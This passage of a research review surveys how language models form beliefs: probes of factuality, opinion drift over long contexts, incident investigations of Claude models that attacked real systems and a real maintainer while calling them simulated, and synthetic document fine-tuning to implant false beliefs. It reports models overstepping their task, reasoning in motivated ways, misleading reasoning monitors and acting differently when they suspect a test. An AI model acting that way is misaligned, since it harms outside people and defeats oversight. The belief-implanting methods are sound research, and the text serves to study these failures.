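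A frame is the kind of situation a text presents itself as part of, such as a story, a test or a real task. A mistaken frame can do more harm than a mistaken fact because it changes how a model interprets everything else it reads. For example, a model that mistakes a real company's website for part of an exercise may damage the site even if it describes the site accurately.

### Keeping track of a story

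Models can follow a story closely. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave a model stories one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how well a concept such as happiness or fear described the story so far. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole. The sadness rating rose when he found frightened creatures trapped further down. Once he had rescued them, happiness rose and sadness fell.

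They then trained probes on the activations at the end of each sentence, when the model had seen only the story and no question about it. The probes predicted the ratings well. Emotions that were close together in the ratings were also close together in the activations, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of distances. Pushing the activations towards happiness shifted the ratings in that direction, so the activations seem to help produce the ratings.

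The ratings that Bigelow and colleagues call beliefs are beliefs about a text. The story is sad when the creatures are trapped, so a model that rates it as sad has made no error about the world. To find out whether a model also accepts a story's claims as true of the world, researchers have to ask it about the world after it has read the story.

### A probe for factuality

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, ran tests of this kind on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They prepared yes-or-no questions, with each answer correct half the time. Some were about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

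They ran each question twice, once with "Yes" supplied as the model's answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations while the model processed that word. This let them examine how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then trained a probe on these activations to predict whether the answer was factual. The probe was a logistic regression, which predicts a two-way outcome from a weighted sum of numbers. They fitted it on 90% of the general questions and tested it on the rest.

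With nothing else in the context, the probe cleanly separated true answers from false ones. Lampinen and colleagues then added a short exchange in which a user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers on purpose. After that exchange, the probe classified wrong answers to new questions as factual and right answers as non-factual. A probe for ethics reversed its classifications in the same way.

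The probe had evidently learned to detect something other than truth. Fine-tuning rewards models for true answers, so in ordinary contexts the true answer is also the expected one, and training a probe only on those contexts can't separate the two. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the general questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange. To be accurate in both cases, the new probe had to rely on a feature that tracks the true answer even when the model is supposed to give the false one.

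They used this probe in the remaining experiments and summarised its readings in a margin score. Let *φ*(*q*, *a*) be the log odds the probe gives that answer *a* to question *q* is factual, and let *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ be the true and false answers. Then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

If the probe gives the true answer log odds of 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the log odds after a conversation are −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means the probe rates the false answers higher overall, though a few strongly reversed questions could outweigh several that haven't changed.

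### What a conversation changed

Lampinen and colleagues tested the probe at successive points in two long conversations. One, from an article published in 2024, was about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Throughout both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same for general facts, but it became negative for questions on the conversation's topic.

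Gemma's own accuracy changed in a similar way.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakra conversation also affected questions about identity, such as whether the model is a large language model. That makes sense, since a text in which the model is a god implies something about what the model is.

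Both conversations were existing scripts that Lampinen and colleagues replayed as if Gemma had taken part in them, changing the model's name to match. They got a similar result when they held the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. They also used a script in which two copies of a model argue, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The probe's readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

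The same sort of claim had much less effect in a text plainly presented as a story than when the model had apparently made it in its own voice. In the story tests, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one. The readings hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious, but still much less than in the conversations.

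The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. This effect of model size is consistent with the persona experiments, in which a larger model needed fewer examples.

### Belief or role

The conversation may have persuaded Gemma that it was conscious, or Gemma may have been playing a character who claims to be conscious, with the probe measuring what was true for that character. Lampinen and colleagues favour the second reading, and their best evidence for it is the argument between the two copies. Each speech brings new arguments, but it would be odd if every one were convincing until the other side replied.

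Training the probe on opposite day doesn't rule out the role-playing explanation. Someone playing that game knows the true answer and deliberately gives another, so a probe that detects "true according to the speaker" would pass the test as easily as one that detects truth. A character who sincerely claims to be a god differs because he believes what he says, but the training data included no such character. Researchers could separate the two possibilities by training a probe on sincere speakers who are wrong.

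Consciousness is also an awkward topic for this purpose, because people disagree about the right answer. Lampinen and colleagues counted the model's denial of having experiences as factual, but a reading that departs from this isn't clearly an error. The chakra conversation is better evidence because its claims are more plainly false.

If a model's position on a claim reverses whenever the speaker changes, the claim is not a belief of the model, because it doesn't hold across situations. It may still belong to a persona. This distinction is only mildly reassuring, because when a persona lasts for a whole conversation, the user gets the persona's answers.

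The results also make it harder to use probes as lie detectors. A monitor that flagged statements the model represents as false would miss some false statements in a conversation like the one about chakras. An older method, which looks for a truth direction without labelled answers, usually did worse than chance on topic questions after a long conversation. Steering was also unreliable, because the same change to the activations could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. But Lampinen and colleagues took their main readings after an answer was in the context, so these readings can't show what caused the model to give it. They also tested only a few conversations.

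### Opinions after long debates and long reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied long contexts without scripted characters. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the question again. The questions were about moral dilemmas, whether to comply with unsafe requests, and political issues such as gun control. Most of these questions have no agreed factual answer, so the experiment measured how stable a model's positions were rather than how accurate.

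In debates, two models argued opposite sides for ten rounds. In persuasion tests, one model tried to change the other's view. In the reading test, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing from either conservative or progressive sources. In the research test, they searched for material themselves.

Geng and colleagues measured behaviour by giving the models tasks in which each available action implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of stated answers that changed, and the second is the percentage of actions that changed.

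| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7, 40.6 | 72.7, 43.3 | 13.5, 10.1 | 1.7, 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9, 40.0 | 27.2, 37.8 | 18.4, 17.8 | 10.6, 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4, 23.9 | 37.8, 25.0 | 12.2, 9.1 | 10.1, 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2, 23.3 | 10.8, 24.7 |

GPT-5's 54.7% is a large shift, and it extended beyond questions on which the model had been almost neutral. On GPT-5's own ratings of its agreement from 0 to 100, debates moved it an average of 29.2 points away from its original side. But defending a side in a debate is itself a kind of role, so some of this may resemble what happened to Gemma.

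Role-playing is a less natural explanation for the reading results, because nobody asked the models to defend what they read. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers to the political questions after reading, but only 1.7% of its answers to the same questions after doing research, so random variation can't explain most of the changes after reading. For Grok 4, the corresponding figures were 27.2% and 10.8%.

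Reading changed these models' positions, while a story about the sun had little effect on Gemma. The difference may be that political books make their claims in earnest, and a model has no stored right answer about gun control to set against them. A model with moderate views might also be right to reconsider after reading a good argument, but it would be worrying if its position depended mostly on what it happened to read last.

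Asking a model for its opinion would miss some of these changes. After debates, Claude's actions changed more often than its stated answers, while GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. In the persuasion tests, stated answers changed mostly in the early rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

A mistaken frame is most dangerous when a model can act on it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Their instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

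In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software, installed it, and the model then got into one company's database. It repeatedly described all this as part of a simulation. Anthropic accepted that explanation in its first report, in July, but withdrew it in September after further experiments.

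One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems it was using were real. Anthropic showed each result the model had received from those systems to a fresh copy of the model, without the preceding text. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address whether the evidence was real.

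These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the copies had to give a verdict and the original model didn't. Context can also reasonably make some difference. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each realistic detail is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the details were independent, ten of them would raise the probability that the internet is real to 91%. But they aren't independent, because a single decision by the designers to copy the internet faithfully would explain all of them, just as one source can explain many matching reports.

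That defence doesn't fully excuse Mythos 5. A test with no internet access would be unlikely to contain a working replica of the whole internet, and the model never systematically checked whether this one did. When real security companies installed its software, it treated them as part of the exercise.

The timing of the model's doubts is also suspicious. Anthropic paused the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure had fallen to about 15%, and it eventually reached almost zero, even though the model was still receiving evidence that the systems were real. The model also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't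 read (27% of answers, compared with 13%).

An unreleased research model in another of the incidents took the question more seriously and ran tests, but it wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. When it was later asked whether it had weighed the evidence fairly, it admitted at least some bias in every answer.

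Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise, and it knew the company was real. But it usually said it had permission to attack, most often supposing the company had an arrangement with the organisers. When Anthropic asked who had granted this permission, the model conceded every time that it had none.

### Telling the model that its target was real

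The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. This time the internet connection was deliberate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 exceeded the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

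The model had called the people it was targeting "personas". If it attacked the maintainer because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in simulated replays of the incident. During long tasks, a summary of the model's earlier work periodically replaces the full text to save space in the context. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

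With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued the task, it attacked as often as before. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the exception, perhaps partly because it was more aware that someone might be testing it. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

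Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One common argument from Mythos 5 was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it isn't evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They found that Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model they tested, including less capable ones.

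The researchers interpret this as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue its task. The one-sidedness may be slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and bad arguments are easier to spot when you know their conclusion is false. But this doesn't affect the comparison between models, because the researchers judged them all by the same standard.

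### How much the false belief explains

The two investigations tried many ways of correcting the models, with very different results.

| Study | Model | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | Continued about as often as before |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | A flat statement that a server was on the public internet | Always abandoned its original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
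| Järviniemi and colleagues | Mythos 5 | 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was real | Attacked in every run |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Mythos 5 | The same information and an instruction not to attack | Attacked in 3 of 25 runs |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Backed off in every run, compared with 5.5% normally |
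| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Acted against the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% normally |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted against the company in 23% of runs, mostly just reading data |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Stopped in every run |

The false-belief explanation fits the unreleased model best, which reliably backed off once its own reasoning included the statement that the situation was real. For Opus 4.7, the important false belief was about permission, so more evidence that the company was real made no difference.

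Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain. The technical signs raised the rate at which it mentioned that the internet might be real, from about 11% to 88% at one point, but didn't change its actions. A flat statement did change its behaviour in Anthropic's experiment, while 16 pieces of information had no effect in AISI's.

The position of the information probably explains some of this disagreement. Anthropic's statement was in the latest result the model had received, while AISI's additions were in a summary of past work that also contained the model's earlier reasons for attacking. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% if it had taken three more steps since. A model's own past actions may work like examples in a prompt. AISI also let the model continue for up to 50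 steps, compared with five in Anthropic's experiment, so it had more chances to return to its plan.

Even a sincere belief that the target was probably simulated wouldn't have justified the attack. In one of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, which is far too high a risk of harming a stranger for the sake of a test. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% without new evidence. Across all the conversations where it had admitted harm was possible, when challenged, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

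Mythos 5's belief that everything was simulated seems to have been partly a result of its plan. That belief fitted the instructions, the model's previous actions and its next step, while the belief that the systems were real conflicted with all three. By then, the model had written much of its context itself, and new evidence also had to fit its own account of the situation.

Anthropic also looked for doubts that the model hadn't expressed, using a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these the tool's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool can generate false descriptions. The experiments with Gemma are another reason for caution, since what a model appears to represent as true can depend on the role it is playing.

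### Monitors and tests

A coherent false account can also mislead whoever supervises the model. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They flagged the other incidents tested but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, caught it.

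Simulated tests pose the opposite problem, because a model in one is right to call its surroundings simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model exceeded 8%. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

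But Astra also correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might have been less willing to attack a target it thought was real. Its attacks were still outside the scope of its task, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation while it was attacking a real person.

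Newer Claude models did much better in these scenarios, with rates of 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the rates depend on the test. In Anthropic's own simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2% of AISI's runs. If that suspicion restrained them, they might behave worse in a real task that doesn't look like a test.

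## Training on coherent false documents

In most of the experiments so far, the false text was in the model's context, so it would not affect a new conversation that did not include it. False text in training data changes the model's weights. A model trained on enough stories about Biden picking Castro could answer "Castro" even without those stories in its context, and it might no longer have the correct answer stored to compare with the false one.

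Synthetic document fine-tuning is further training on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Researchers use it to give models false beliefs. Because they control what the documents contain, their experiments also provide some of the clearest evidence of how training on coherent falsehoods affects models.

### From one description to 40,000 documents

Stewart Slocum and colleagues refined and tested the method in *Believe It or Not*. One of their false claims was that cakes should bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. Their procedure had four steps:

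1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true. It included background, supporting reasoning and consequences.
2. A language model listed types of document that such a world might contain, such as textbooks and news articles. It then came up with ideas for documents of each type and wrote them.
3. A model criticised each document and revised it.
4. They trained the target model to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

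The description matters because false claims have implications for other facts. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the Earth's year might have a different length, unless something else kept it the same. Documents written separately could easily contradict each other on this point, but a shared description settles it in advance. In BonJour's terms, the description adds connections and removes unexplained anomalies.

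The web pages help stop the model from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations. For the same reason, each false document begins with a special tag that the model isn't trained to predict. The model learns to associate writing about the claim with the tag, but it still learns the claim.

By the reasoning about witnesses, 40,000 documents based on one description provide no more evidence than a single report. But this kind of training doesn't require a model to identify where its documents came from, and each document pushes the weights in much the same direction. Writing the documents for one claim cost only about $80.

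### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pre-training, and they measure it in three ways.

The first test is whether the model uses the claim in related reasoning. Researchers might ask it for software to control a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, or a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. None of these requests mentions the right temperature for baking a cake, but the answers depend on it.

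The second question is whether the model still asserts the claim when challenged. In one version, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In others, they asked it to find errors in a text supporting the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

The third is whether the claim resembles known facts in the model's activations.

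They applied these tests to 24 false claims of four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports |
| Subtle technical claims | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
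| Blatant falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and document training was compared with prompting and direct editing. Prompting used the most effective of 20 persuasive sets of instructions that another model wrote for each claim. Direct editing calculated a change to the weights that would replace one association, such as the one between France and Paris, with another.

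### Prompted and trained falsehoods compared

Direct editing did badly throughout. It often implanted one part of a claim without the rest, perhaps because it changes single associations and each claim was a whole story.

Prompting and document training both led the model to act on the false claims, except the blatant ones. Some effects extended to subjects quite far from the claims themselves. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

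When challenged, prompted models often abandoned the claim, while trained models usually kept it. In debates, trained models often argued back, citing details from the invented world. This may be partly because a prompted model that is told it has learned something false can find a suspicious claim in its instructions. A trained model has no such text to check, because training leaves no record of which documents a claim came from.

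Training on blatant falsehoods produced much more fragile beliefs. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that contained it, so its acceptance of the law fell short of belief.

More reasoning didn't help the model reject false claims. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, also trained on false documents, think for up to 1,200 tokens about whether its knowledge was reliable. It switched between the false claim and the true one partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one response, it noted that 350 °F is the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450 °F.

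To test whether the trained models were only playing along, the researchers told an untrained model to pretend that the claims were true. It gave the false answers to direct questions but mostly dropped them when told to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the trained models mostly kept them.

The results for the most recent events are less impressive than they look, because the model often favoured the false claim before any training. The researchers had picked surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false claim was that the event hadn't happened.

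### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model's internal representations of implanted claims resemble those of true statements. They trained a probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. The probe classified most claims implanted through training as true, as it did with claims supplied in a prompt, and it classified the original facts as false. The only exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods.

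So claims could still pass this test even though models abandoned them when challenged. This kind of probe may detect whether a claim fits the current text, as the factuality probe did in Gemma's conversations.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any single direction in the activations that would separate true claims from false ones. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-parameter model, and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

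Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claim. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

### What makes the documents effective

Slocum and colleagues tested which qualities of the documents affect belief by improving a poor set in different ways. The original documents were vague, sometimes contradicted the description and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as "[Name Here]" where a name should be. Revising them to agree with the description, or to support it more directly, greatly increased the model's belief, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

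The apparent credibility of the sources hardly mattered either. The results were about the same whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

This contrasts with the models that preferred a government table to one from social media. Those models had to choose between conflicting sources, while here every document agreed. Credibility might matter more in training if trusted and untrusted documents contradicted each other.

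With the total fixed at 40,000 texts, varied documents worked about as well as paraphrases of the original description on direct questions, but they led the model to use the claim much more in indirect reasoning. This may be because paraphrases teach the model only to repeat the claim, while recipes, oven manuals and bakery inspection reports that treat the claim as true also teach some of its consequences.

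Belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and blatant falsehoods needed more. The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training, which explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Larger models were at least as susceptible as smaller ones, across model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters.

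*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that models could often recall an implanted fact when asked but did not act on it during tasks. The researchers got better results by leaving out the tag and sometimes the web pages, and by writing documents closer to the eventual task. For example, if the task was to revise a program, a document about how regulations affect such revisions worked better than one about the regulations in general.

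### Documents marked as false

A warning label seems an obvious way to let a model read false documents without believing them. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a line saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. They also tried a longer warning that identified the false parts, and a line calling the document a fake from "Makebelievistan".

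The warnings weakened belief in blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on the more plausible claims. The models could understand the warnings, since they easily detected them and identified the contents as false when asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

A likely reason is that a model in training only has to predict the text. Learning the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F helps it predict the rest of a false document, whether or not the document begins with a warning. The model could instead learn that the claim holds only in documents with warnings, but nothing in the training rewards it for making that distinction.

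Telling the model to pretend that a false description was true worked better at preventing belief in it than warning that it was false. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which its instructions gave the false description, called it false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed these instructions, the model no longer gave the false answers. With ordinary documents, the same approach prevented belief in the blatant falsehoods but only weakened belief in the others.

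Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model attributed the false claims to a role, so training changed that role rather than the model's usual persona. This would fit the finding that a science-fiction story affected Gemma much less than a conversation in which Gemma seemed to speak for itself. The model may also not have needed to store the false claims because it could read them in its instructions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warnings also summarised the false description and didn't prevent belief.

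### Training a model to believe its prompt

Document training requires a separate run for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make one model that would believe any claim placed in a special field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the field before each document. They then filled the field with facts the model hadn't seen in training.

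A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the field, even in its reasoning. A response with a phrase like "according to the facts provided" didn't count, because it attributes the claim to a source instead of asserting it. By this measure, belief in unseen facts on simple questions rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000.

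The starting figure is low partly because the original model often cited the prompt as its source. In a smaller experiment, it acted on the fact in 30% of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. Training on 40 facts, with 500 documents for each, raised these figures to 57% and 32%. The trained model therefore used the facts more often and was less likely to cite the prompt when it did.

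The new facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. The trend held for false facts from two public collections, but at a lower level.

These beliefs were deeper than those produced by ordinary prompting, though not as deep as those produced by training on each fact directly. The model used the claims in causal reasoning and rough estimates nearly as often as a model trained on each one, but it gave them up more readily when a user insisted twice that reliable sources disagreed.

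The experiment also bears on how models come to believe false claims outside the context that marks them. The model was trained at three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. At the lowest rate, it believed the training facts only when they were in the special field. At the two higher rates, it also began to believe them when the field was absent.

### Reading falsity from the activations

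A model that never mentions its source may have learned only to keep quiet about it. Sutradhar and Roger therefore looked for signs that the model internally treated the claim as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model's computation into words. For activations *h* at layer *ℓ*, it calculates

$$\text{scores} = W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)$$

The matrix *J* approximates how changing these activations would affect the final layer. The model's last steps, rescaling and multiplying by the matrix *W*, then give every token a score. If "false", "wrong" or "mistaken" scores highly while the model repeats a claim, that suggests the model represents the claim as false.

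Such words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely for false facts in the special field as for true ones. This is some evidence that the trained model was not secretly rejecting the claims.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because the absence of words like "false" doesn't show belief. The researchers fitted the lens to the original model, and training may have changed how the model represents falsity. Training may also have weakened this signal more generally, since the trained models' readings were also lower than the original's when false statements appeared elsewhere in the prompt, outside the special field.

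The original model's high reading also needs to be interpreted with some care. Because that model wouldn't assert the false claims itself, the researchers measured its activations while it processed text from the trained model. The trained model was processing text it had written itself, so the two measurements aren't directly equivalent.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the field. This raised its belief scores, but the rewarded behavior was nearly the same as what the scores measure. They acknowledge that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the field without believing the claims any more than before.

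### False claims among true ones

Developers often train an existing model further on newly collected text, a step called continued pre-training. This text will contain errors alongside correct statements. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 subjects. Some texts gave the true answer and others a false one, and the researchers varied the mixture.

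| Share of texts with the false answer | How often models gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 to 9% |
| 50% | 27 to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

Another 25 to 35% of answers typically matched neither version, so when the texts were evenly split between the two, true answers were probably only modestly ahead. The models' answers seem to have roughly followed the balance of the training texts. These texts covered only the chosen subjects, so a 10% share here is far more concentrated than 10% of the claims about one subject scattered through a normal training set.

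Churina and colleagues also recorded which answer the model found more probable at different points in training. For a true answer *y*⁺ and a false one *y*⁻, they calculated

$$\Delta = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

A model prefers the true answer when Δ is positive. Preferences often stayed the same for a long time and then flipped quickly. Some of this suddenness comes from recording only the sign of Δ, which hides any gradual decline.

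That hidden decline can be large. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In the smallest model, for facts where the true capital was still more probable, its average lead fell from 18.4 to 0.15 in log probability per token. A test that checked only for the right answer would have missed this decline.

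### Wrong answers and wrong decisions

Tian and Rizoiu mainly wanted to know whether models act on false facts they have learned. In their game, a player must find a country's capital among eight city cards. The player follows a fixed rule and asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four of the cards. Let *b*ⱼ be 1 if the model answers yes to question *j*, and let *w*ⱼ(*a*) be 1 if card *a* is among the four cards in that question. The player picks the card that disagrees with the fewest answers:

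$$\hat a = \arg\min_a \sum_{j=1}^{7} |b_j - w_j(a)|$$

Any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, so one wrong answer can't change the result. For each model trained on false statements, another copy was trained the same way, but with the true capitals. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Preferred the false capital when asked directly | Chose it in the game after true training | Chose it in the game after false training |
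|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

The game tolerates errors, which hides some of the effect, but the effect was also limited on single questions. When a question separated the true capital from the false one, Qwen2.5-0.5B favoured the false capital 42% of the time after training on false documents, compared with 27 to 29% after training on true ones.

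These results look very different from those for the cake temperature, which models used in many kinds of tasks. The likely reason is that Tian and Rizoiu used short statements in fixed patterns, while Slocum and colleagues used varied documents that described the consequences of the false claim. Their own paraphrases also affected direct answers more than indirect reasoning. The models and tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but repetition seems to be enough to change a model's answer, while a coherent body of text seems to do more to change how the model uses that answer.

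False training also caused errors that didn't involve the false capital. Gemma's success rate in the game was 88.1% after true training and 61.7% after false training, a much bigger gap than its extra choices of the false card can explain. When some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match may be a third city.

Training on the truth afterwards didn't always repair this. In one experiment, corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but found it in the game only 10.8% of the time, worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models never trained on the false statements reached 88.4% after the same correction. When the original false statements had appeared next to true ones instead of replacing them, corrected models succeeded 82.7% of the time.

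### A story that outlasted its number

Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, using 12 requests, ten of which didn't mention arson. Models trained on the posts asserted that there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, and others gave 133, 13 or 18.

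To separate the effect of the number from that of the story, they rewrote the posts with either 24 or 183 people, and with either charges over deliberate fires or arrests for arson. The arrest wording produced the false story in 58% of answers when the number was 24 and 67% when it was 183, while the charge wording never produced it. Checking these models by searching for the false number would therefore miss many of the false accounts.

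### Research uses

Researchers have good reasons to give models false beliefs. They can make a model think that nobody is testing it to see whether it behaves differently, build a model with a known flaw to test whether auditors can find it, or replace dangerous knowledge with plausible errors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, used documents about a fictional situation to train a model to produce a particular marker. It generated 75 document types for each of 11 key facts and 40 ideas for each type, or 33,000 ideas in all.

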